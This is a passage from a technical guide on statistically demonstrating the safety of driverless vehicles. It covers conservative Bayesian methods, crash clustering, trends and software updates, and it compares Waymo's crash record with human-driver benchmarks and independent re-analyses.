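The method in *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate probability of failure for each driving situation and updates it as evidence accumulates. Separate estimates show which situations the vans handle poorly, but each estimate is based on less driving. If 5% of the vans' miles are in heavy rain, the fleet would have to drive 60 million miles in total to prove its injury claim for heavy rain alone.

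Scenario tests also help developers find and fix faults, though not always better than ordinary driving does. Suppose a developer divides its tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario. A fault that appears only when children run into the road gets ten times as many tests as it would in random driving, where such encounters make up 0.1% of the total. A fault in following other vehicles, which makes up 90% of random driving, gets one ninetieth as many. Faults also differ in how much they matter. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of their faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing them would hardly have improved reliability.

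Simulated results also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces road behavior. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, the vehicle has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios, or 2.9%, which meets the requirement.

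The developers then run 50,000 simulations and estimate the near-miss rate at between 2.7% and 3.0%. That range covers only chance variation within the simulator. The simulator passed a check that allowed a difference of two percentage points, so the rate on the road could lie well outside that range.

The check is much weaker for crashes, because five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the road sample, but not a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. The company would also need evidence that the simulator models braking, sensors and other road users correctly, and it should repeat the comparison as the vans' road record grows.

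## Checking whether the record supports the calculation

The requirement of 3.0 million crash-free miles depends on a constant crash rate and independence between miles. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 survey of statistical studies of self-driving safety that researchers usually make such assumptions for mathematical convenience. The results can still be useful approximations. The van company will have too few injury crashes to test the assumptions directly, so it has to check them on more common events, such as hard braking and minor collisions, and argue that injury crashes behave the same way.

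### Crashes that come in clusters

A software flaw causes errors whenever the vans meet the situation that exposes it, and such situations tend to last. A van that misreads the temporary lanes at a set of roadworks will probably misread them again the next morning, and so will the other vans, because they run the same software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give two more reasons to expect errors to cluster. One error can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely, and conditions can keep getting worse, as when an aircraft flies into turbulent weather.

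Counts also vary more than a Poisson process predicts when the event rate differs from van to van or street to street. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), a paper on medical trials, describes the same effect among patients whose event rates are similar but not identical. The expected number of events stays the same, but the variance increases. *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) says this extra variation is usual in traffic crashes, and Li and colleagues found it in their American crash data.

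In a Poisson process, counts from equal stretches of driving have a variance equal to their mean. The company can therefore divide its record into stretches of, say, 10,000 miles and compare the variance of the counts with their mean. Suppose ten stretches contain 2, 8, 1, 4, 7, 2, 1, 8, 5 and 2 cases of hard braking. The mean is 4 and the variance is 8, a ratio of 2. A Poisson process would produce a ratio that high in only about 4% of records of this length.

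Test fleets have had ratios of this size. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 times that automated driving ended during tests by four companies on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. After they allowed for mileage and a steady trend, the ratio was 2.0 for Waymo, 3.0 for Pony AI, and 1.1 for both Cruise and Zoox.

Clustering that doubles the variance roughly doubles the miles the vans need. For example, if injury crashes always come in pairs and the vans average one crash per million miles, they average one pair per two million miles, and the number of crashes in a million miles has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The chance of no crashes in n million miles is then e^(−n/2) instead of e^(−n), so it falls to 5% at 6.0 million miles instead of 3.0 million.

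Other clustering patterns lengthen the crash-free test less. If two-thirds of the clusters are single crashes and the average cluster has 1.5 crashes, the variance can still double, but the test needs 4.5 million miles. Doubling the variance doubles the miles needed to estimate a rate to a given precision, whatever the pattern.

The company should group its crashes by cause to see whether a few flaws account for most of them. It can also prevent some clusters by closing a street to the whole fleet after a collision there until engineers find the cause. If clusters remain, a simple correction is to multiply the required miles by the measured ratio.

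### Doubting independence when nothing has failed

An assessor cannot check a record for clusters of failures if it contains no failures. Salako and Zhao calculate how much an assessor's doubt about independence should reduce confidence in such a record. They use the Klotz model, which has two unknowns: x, the probability of a failure in any given mile, and λ, the probability of a failure in a mile if the previous mile had one. If λ equals x, the miles are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. The correlation between neighbouring miles is (λ − x)/(1 − x).

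The probability of n miles without a failure is:

(1 − x) × [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

When λ equals x, this is (1 − x)^n, as in the ordinary calculation. When λ is 1, it is 1 − x, however large n is. Such a system would fail in every mile after its first failure, so a long clean record is no evidence against it.

Milder versions of the problem are plausible, although no real van would crash in every mile. The vans may have met only easy conditions so far, and may crash repeatedly when the city opens a tram line. Salako and Zhao also mention checks that miss failures, which for the vans could be a sensor that does not register light impacts.

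Salako and Zhao combine the Klotz model with CBI. The assessor states a prior probability that failures cluster, and the worst case assigns all of it to vans with λ = 1 and a crash rate just above the limit. The following figures come from applying their method to the vans, with the earlier 80% prior confidence that the rate is one injury crash per ten million miles or better.

| Prior probability that failures cluster | Crash-free miles for 95% confidence | Highest confidence from a crash-free record |
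|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 million | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | 2.1 million | 97.7%, after 5.1 million miles |
| 5% | Never reached | 91.2%, after 3.3 million miles |

After the peak, more crash-free driving lowers the guarantee. With a 1% doubt, the guarantee drops below 95% again at about 14 million miles. By then, even vans that average one injury crash per ten million miles would probably have had one, whereas the explanation with λ = 1 is no less likely than before.

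A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability below 0.000047 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. A prior probability of 0.35% that failures cluster raises that limit to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

Failures can help here, because a system with λ = 1 would have kept failing after the first one. Salako and Zhao find that after a few isolated failures, confidence can eventually approach 100% if the prior doubt about independence is small enough. This takes many more miles, though, and more still if some of the failures were consecutive. A protection system simple enough to contain no faults also avoids the eventual decline, because a perfect system would explain a clean record of any length. Nobody can plausibly claim that learned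 perception software is free of faults. The company would do better to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations, for instance by testing its impact sensors and checking whether the vans' routes have been unusually easy.

### When the roads get easier

Suppose the company expands into the suburbs in its second year and counts collisions of every severity.

| Roads | Year 1 miles | Year 1 collisions | Per million miles | Year 2 miles | Year 2 collisions | Per million miles |
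|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 900,000 | 36 | 40 | 400,000 | 18 | 45 |
| Suburbs | 300,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,600,000 | 20 | 12.5 |
| All | 1,200,000 | 39 | 32.5 | 2,000,000 | 38 | 19 |

The overall rate fell by 42%, although the rate rose on both kinds of road. It fell because the suburbs, which were always easier, went from a quarter of the mileage to four-fifths. The two increases are small enough to be due to chance, but these figures are no evidence that the vans drive better than they did.

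To compare the years fairly, the company can apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix of roads. That gives 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 12.5, or 36.9 collisions per million miles, compared with 32.5 in the first year. Li and colleagues adjust for many characteristics at once. They model the expected crashes on each stretch of road as its traffic exposure multiplied by a rate that depends on those characteristics. For a claim about future deliveries, the company should weight its rates by the mix of roads the vans will use.

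Seasons change the mix in the same way. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a vehicle's winter record can support a claim about summer. In their invented example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones are adverse, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The company could not use the same argument to apply a summer record to winter, because it would have no reason to believe that winter was as safe.

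If the fleet is growing, the company should look for changes against cumulative miles, not calendar dates.

### Testing for a trend

In a non-constant Poisson process, the crash rate can change as the miles accumulate. The number of crashes in a stretch of driving still follows a Poisson distribution, but its mean is the area under the rate curve over that stretch. The probability of no crashes is e raised to the power of minus that area.

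A crash-free record therefore supports a claim about the average rate over the whole record, which may differ from the current rate. Suppose the vans' injury crash rate was 0.5 per million miles for the first two million miles and 2 per million for the next million. The expected number of crashes is 3.0, the same as if the rate had been one per million throughout. The chance of a crash-free record is 5% in both cases, but in the first case the vans' current crash rate is twice what the company claims.

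The Laplace test is a simple check for a trend in the collision rate. If the rate is constant, collisions fall evenly along the record, so their average position should be near the middle. For n collisions in T miles, the standard deviation of that average is T/√(12n). The vans had 39 collisions in their first 1.2 million miles, so the standard deviation is about 55,000 miles. If the average position were 720,000 miles, it would be 2.2 standard deviations past the midpoint of 600,000. A constant rate would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only about 3% of the time, so we would conclude that the rate had probably risen.

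Clustering can produce a false trend. If it doubles the variance, the standard deviation rises to 78,000 miles, and the same result would occur by chance about 13% of the time. In the Californian data, Pan and colleagues estimated that Waymo's take-over rate fell by about 2% a month, which was weak evidence of improvement under the Poisson model. After they corrected for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, remained clear.

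The rate may vary even if the test finds no trend. With only three injury crashes, the test detects a trend only if their average position falls in roughly the first or last sixth of the record. The test can also miss a rate that rises every winter and falls every summer, so the company should also compare crash rates between seasons.

### What survives a software update

If the company installs a new version every six weeks, each version drives about 155,000 miles. The ordinary test requires 3.0 million crash-free miles, so testing each version from scratch would take a fleet about 19 times as large. Counting all the miles driven by earlier versions is also hard to justify, because a retrained detector may miss pedestrians whom the old one found.

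*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, combines an old system's record with an assessor's confidence that the replacement is better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) connects the problem of assessing a replacement to established certification arguments such as "proven-in-use".

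Zhao and colleagues developed a version for self-driving vehicles in their 2020 paper on operational testing. Let X be the old version's crash rate and Y the new version's. As before, the assessor states a goal ε, a floor and the confidence θ that X meets the goal. The assessor also states φ, the confidence that Y is no higher than X. The worst prior divides the probability among three possibilities:

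- Both versions meet the goal exactly, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are at the limit the company wants to rule out, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is as safe as the floor allows and the new one is at the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

The last possibility is the most troublesome, because the old version's excellence could fully account for its record while the new version is still too dangerous. Suppose the old version has driven 1.73 million miles without an injury crash, enough for 95% confidence when θ is 0.8. With the same goal and floor as before, the requirements for the new version are as follows.

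| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further crash-free miles | Time at the fleet's present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 0.29 million | 11 weeks |
| 95% | 1.04 million | 9 months |
| 80% | 2.41 million | 21 months |

Even at 99%, the company would install the next version before it had finished testing this one. At 80%, it would do better to ignore the old record if it could defend an 80% prior confidence that the new version itself meets the goal. It would then need only 1.73 million miles. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. After 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no further miles if φ is 100%, about 19 million at 99%, and about 170 million at 80%.

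Small doubts also add up over successive updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the vans worse, there is about an 8% chance that at least one update in a year will do so.

As in the Klotz model, too much good evidence can reduce confidence. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the assessor has not said that the new version would match an exceptionally safe predecessor. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger condition called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be confident, to degree φ, that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true rate was. As the old record grows, the guaranteed confidence in the new version then approaches:

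φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here n is the new version's own crash-free mileage and p is the limit. Before the new version has driven any miles, the expression equals φ. A company that could justify a φ of 95% would therefore approach 95% confidence from the old record alone, but only as that record became very long.

Whether the condition holds depends on what the engineers changed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed. For the vans, that argument must also account for new dangers, such as the monitor needlessly stopping a van in front of a lorry. The case that the condition holds is much weaker if the engineers retrained the detector, because retraining can change the output for any image. The company might still reuse evidence about parts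 that the update did not change, such as the accuracy of the stop-sign map.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, consider systems that an assessor thinks may have no faults. An assessor could think this of a simple monitor built from ordinary rules, but is unlikely to think it of the whole van.

### Why fewer take-overs do not establish safety

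During tests with safety drivers, companies count take-overs, in which the driver intervenes or the vehicle detects a problem and hands over control. The rate usually falls as the software matures. Reliability growth models, developed to predict software failures as programmers fix faults, can extrapolate this decline. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found them useful for planning tests, but argued against using the predictions to decide whether a vehicle is safe.

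The take-over rate depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose the vans create 50 dangerous situations in one month. The drivers take over in 45 of them and also intervene 55 times when nothing is wrong, for a total of 100 take-overs. A year later, the vans create 40 dangerous situations over the same distance. The drivers now trust the software more and watch it less closely, so they take over in 30 of those situations and intervene needlessly 20 times. Take-overs have halved, from 100 to 50, but dangerous situations that nobody caught have doubled, from 5 to 10. A company can also lower the rate by discouraging its drivers from intervening.

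Even if the count is perfect, the latest update may have made the software worse, because a falling failure rate shows only that the software improved on average. A growth model extrapolates from earlier versions, so it will not reflect a bad update until failures arrive sooner than it predicted. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong even when they are generally accurate, and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

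A growth model could still help justify the prior confidence in a CBI calculation. The company would first have to remove needless take-overs from the data and add the dangerous situations that drivers missed. It would also need evidence that the model's past predictions at, say, 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked this.

### When the log omits the kind of failure

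Pooling can also combine different kinds of failure, such as a monitor's needless interventions and its missed dangers. In their August 2026 study of operational data, Salako and Muhammad measure the effect of this by comparing four assessors. Two know only the total number of failures, and two also know how many were of each kind. Within each pair, one assessor sets a minimum only for the total probability of failure, and the other sets a separate minimum for the probability of each kind.

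The data are illustrative and do not come from a fleet. Each assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in no more than 1.09 of every ten billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a stated limit. As long as the monitor has no failures, all four need the same number of decisions. Their requirements differ greatly if it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once:

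| What the assessor knows | Minimum set for | Further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | Either the total or each kind | About 10 billion |
| Failures of each kind | Each kind | About 10 trillion |
| Failures of each kind | The total only | No number is enough |

The last result arises because a good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of mistake. In the worst case, a mistake of that kind is therefore overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who sees only a total cannot account for this possibility.

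The same reasoning applies to the vans after one injury crash. The earlier calculation required 6.2 million miles, with a minimum rate of one crash per hundred million miles. If the company divides that minimum equally between crashes from needless stops and crashes from failures to stop, and knows which kind the injury crash was, the requirement rises to 7.6 million miles.

If the company has lost this information, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures and using the lowest result. Two failures can be divided in three ways: both of one kind, both of the other, or one of each.

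The size of the gap in Salako and Muhammad's example has little direct bearing on a real fleet, because one van making ten decisions a second would need about 2,900 years of driving to make 900 billion, and they do not convert monitor failures into crashes. They also limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

### Deciding which miles to pool

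The company can use this procedure before it adds up the miles in its safety case:

1. Divide the record at every software release, hardware change, new district and change of season. Choose these boundaries before looking at the crash counts, so that nobody can draw them around a bad month.
2. Leave out miles during which the vans could not have recorded a crash. Keep driving outside the ODD separate, but count any crash there against the claim that the monitor keeps the vans within it.
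3. Calculate rates by road type and weather, and weight them by the driving the company expects to do next.
4. Compare the stretches using common events, and test for trends and clusters. Pool stretches only if there are enough events to have revealed a difference that matters, such as a doubling of the rate.
5. Across a software update, pool the miles in full only if the change cannot affect driving, as with a new delivery message for customers. For other updates, use the two-variable prior with a defended φ, or start a new count.
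6. Increase the required miles to allow for any clustering that remains, and report the latest version's own record beside the pooled result.

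## Comparing a fleet's crash record with human drivers

Even with a crash rate it trusts, the van company still has to show that the rate is low enough. The standards do not set a figure, so most developers compare their vehicles with human drivers. This comparison is easy to get wrong because people leave many crashes unreported and mostly drive on different streets from the fleet. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, is the best real example because it has published the largest record of driverless driving.

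### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports on its safety data hub that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had with a human benchmark, the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
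|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution and that the human benchmark is exact. Treating the benchmark as exact has little effect on the intervals, because people drive billions of miles in these cities and nearly all the chance variation is in Waymo's crash count. The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report before publication. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

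A fleet with this record would meet the van company's limit of one injury crash per million miles, since the whole interval lies below it. In Los Angeles, Waymo had about 58 injury crashes in 67 million miles, or 0.86 per million. A fleet with that record would not meet the limit, because the interval reaches 1.1.

### How the published figures changed

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues began the series with *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, which covered 7.1 million miles driven up to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. The later journal version gave 80%. The data hub followed in 2024 with about 22 million miles, summarised in Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Of the earlier releases, the two most recent reported results to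 December 2025 and, in Waymo (2026), to March 2026.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | – | – | 80% |
| June 2024 | 22 million | – | 84% | 73% |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

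Most of the rise from 73% to 82% probably came from a change in method rather than better driving. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), in October 2024 the company began weighting the human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. This raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Against the higher benchmark, the same Waymo crashes would have given about 79% instead of 73%.

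All three serious-injury figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, so the percentage rose because the fleet drove 100 million more miles without another serious crash. If the fleet's true rate had not changed, the chance of this would have been about 17%, so this record is weak evidence of improvement.

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current record. It divides crashes into eleven types and finds the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The June 2026 data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark.

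### One injury comparison, choice by choice

Every figure above depends on decisions that an analyst could have made differently. Injury crashes show how much each one matters.

The analyst has to pick an outcome that both sides record in the same way. Robotaxi companies report minor scrapes that human drivers generally don't, so counting all contacts would make any robotaxi look unsafe by comparison. Injuries and airbag deployments are better choices because people report them more often and they matter more. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt, inside or outside its car, but it includes only crashes in which something touched the car. Police databases work the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither side counts a vehicle that causes two others to collide without being touched itself.

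The fleet and human crash rates must also use the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human figure should also count vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An analyst who takes the first number from a government summary makes the fleet look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

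Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the company operates. Its estimates of the human injury rate range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Weighting by district accounts for people hailing taxis mostly in dense areas, where drivers crash more. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the weighting cannot account for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

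Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. On that estimate, police records include 68% of injury crashes, so the analyst divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and combines several sources, so it has no simple confidence interval and may be wrong for a particular city.

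The last choice is whether to exclude crashes that someone else caused. Waymo includes them all. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions, the type with the smallest reduction, at 48%. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Removing front-to-rear crashes from both Waymo's record and the human benchmark would raise the overall reduction to 89%, so including every crash makes Waymo's record look worse.

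| Method | Human injury rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published comparison | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without weighting by district | About 2.9 | 77% |
| Without correcting for unreported crashes | 2.6 | 74% |
| Without either | About 2.0 | 66% |
| Without either, and using crashes instead of crashed vehicles | About 1.1 | 39% |
| Published method, without front-to-rear crashes | 3.2 | 89% |

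The rows without district weighting use the ratio that Waymo published in 2024, so they are approximate, but the choice of method still affects the result much more than chance does. The statistical interval runs from 79% to 85%, while dropping two reasonable corrections lowers the estimate to 66%. A safety case that quotes only the interval would understate the uncertainty.

The van company should include crashes that others caused, because drivers will rear-end a van that brakes for shadows, and the police would blame those drivers. Judging fault from written accounts is also risky. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read operators' descriptions of their crashes. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang attributes the discrepancy to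 how operators frame their accounts.

### Injuries and deaths

Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the same cities. The reduction is still about two-thirds without either correction. The reduction in airbag crashes, which Waymo does not correct for under-reporting, is the same 82%. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is also very unlikely to be due to chance, though the estimate of its exact size is based on three crashes.

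*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. By the earlier formula, a fleet would need between 214 and 273 million miles without a death to show that it has a lower death rate, or between 340 and 430 million with one death. Waymo's mileage has only now reached that range, and the national rate is a poor benchmark for it because so many people die on freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it operates, and it reports deaths only as part of the serious-injury category.

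The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it may soon be feasible to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Estimating the rate to within 20% is much harder. The 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for this would take about 43 years at the current pace, and longer if the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Those are good results for dangers that people create, but a set of crashes by human drivers can't include the kinds that only a machine would cause.

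### Insurance claims and outside re-analyses

Insurance claims are another way to count crashes. A liability claim reaches the insurer even if nobody calls the police, and it usually means that someone holds the insured driver responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims per mile and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a larger study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

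That study also addresses a weakness of the police data, whose average drivers include people in old cars without modern safety features. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. The insurance studies are not fully independent, since Waymo researchers co-wrote the first and Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the second.

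The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a more independent check, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged. They then read each remaining account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes.

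The injury figure agrees closely with Waymo's. In San Francisco, however, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo now claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures measure different outcomes, and part of the gap comes from human drivers not reporting crashes that a reasonable person would report. Waymo also notes that California police data miss many property-damage-only crashes. But IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California, so the San Francisco figure remains partly unexplained.

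The estimated human crash rate in San Francisco matters because the city accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. If the true rate there were half of Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 76% instead of 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, also separates striking another vehicle from being struck. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. This is evidence against the suspicion that the overall result comes from robotaxis stopping abruptly and leaving the drivers who hit them with the blame.

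### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the methods, employs the researchers and benefits if the comparison favors its cars. It can point out that federal law requires the crash reports, that anyone can download its data, and that the IIHS re-analysis reached a similar result. It also revised its methods after two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted it in 2024, and the revision added six older crashes to its injury count. But only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, so IIHS had to use the company's mileage figures. Two of the IIHS researchers had also helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind, which is a reason for a third group to repeat the work.

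Analysts also worry that Waymo stays on urban roads it has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Matching the benchmark to the same streets makes the comparison fair there, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. None of the five cities gets much snow, for example. For a safety case, this limits the claim more than it weakens the evidence, because the case covers only the system's ODD.

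A less obvious problem is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the vehicle had someone in it. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for Waymo, but the delivery vans never carry anyone, so their company should compare injuries to people outside the vehicle for both its vans and human drivers. Otherwise it could present having no driver to injure as evidence of better driving.

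Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. The company says that these staff supply information while the car keeps driving itself, and that an outside auditor has approved the arrangement. The crash record is therefore evidence about the cars and their support staff together. If a company halved the number of staff per car, it could not assume that the crash rate would stay the same.

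A fleet's crash record is weakest as evidence about rare failures that affect many vehicles at once. Every car runs much the same software, so a bad update or a lost network connection could disable hundreds of them in an hour. Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which someone hits a stopped robotaxi. They would not include an ambulance that arrived late because stopped robotaxis blocked the street. A long record of separate crashes also gives little information about a fault that has never occurred, and the confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and treats the crash record as a later check on that decision.

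### The federal crash-reporting order

All these studies except the insurance ones depend on an order that NHTSA issued in 2021, the Standing General Order. It requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if their automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. An amendment took effect in June 2025, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out the present rules for automated driving systems:

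- Within five days, a company must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- By the fifteenth of the next month, it must report other crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its own vehicle did the striking.

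Before the amendment, companies had to report damage of any amount. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports for months without crashes, duplicate reports from several companies about one crash, and scheduled updates when nothing had changed. It removed the form's fields for the address and for whether police were investigating. It also removed the postcode, but restored it in September 2025.

The new threshold reduces paperwork but makes the data somewhat less useful for research. A light bump now counts if the robotaxi hits another car but not if the other car hits the robotaxi. No human crash data follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total crash rate, covering all severities, with that of human drivers. It expects no effect on its injury figures. But as NHTSA describes the threshold, a company need not report a gentle rear-end collision that leaves someone with a sore neck if nobody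 goes to hospital and the damage is small. Waymo may well report such crashes anyway. Rear-end collisions make up so much of its injury record that a researcher should check whether it does before comparing injury rates from before and after the change.

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect crash reports for three more years under the amended rules. It expected about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. After receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA published *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) in May and invited more comments until late June.

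The order has never required companies to report how many miles they drive, because NHTSA designed it to find defects, and a single crash can reveal a defect whatever the mileage. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. Even counting incidents requires cleaning the data. Jang started with 3,773 filings and had 2,450 incidents after removing repeated versions, duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope. Tow counts can also mislead about severity. In 791 of these incidents only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

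### Operators that do not publish their mileage

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, some possibly with a safety driver aboard. IIHS could not calculate Zoox's crash rate because the company did not publish its mileage. Human drivers in the cities IIHS studied had about four such crashes per million miles. Zoox's rate would match theirs if it had driven 2.5 million miles, and would be close to Waymo's if it had driven 8 million. Even if the mileage were known, 10 crashes are so few that the upper end of the rate's 95% interval would be almost four times the lower end.

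Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose driverless permits California suspended in 2023, had 50 such crashes and no published mileage either. Its reports are also easy to miss, because Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searches for "None" between 2021 and 2024 finds 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and could mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

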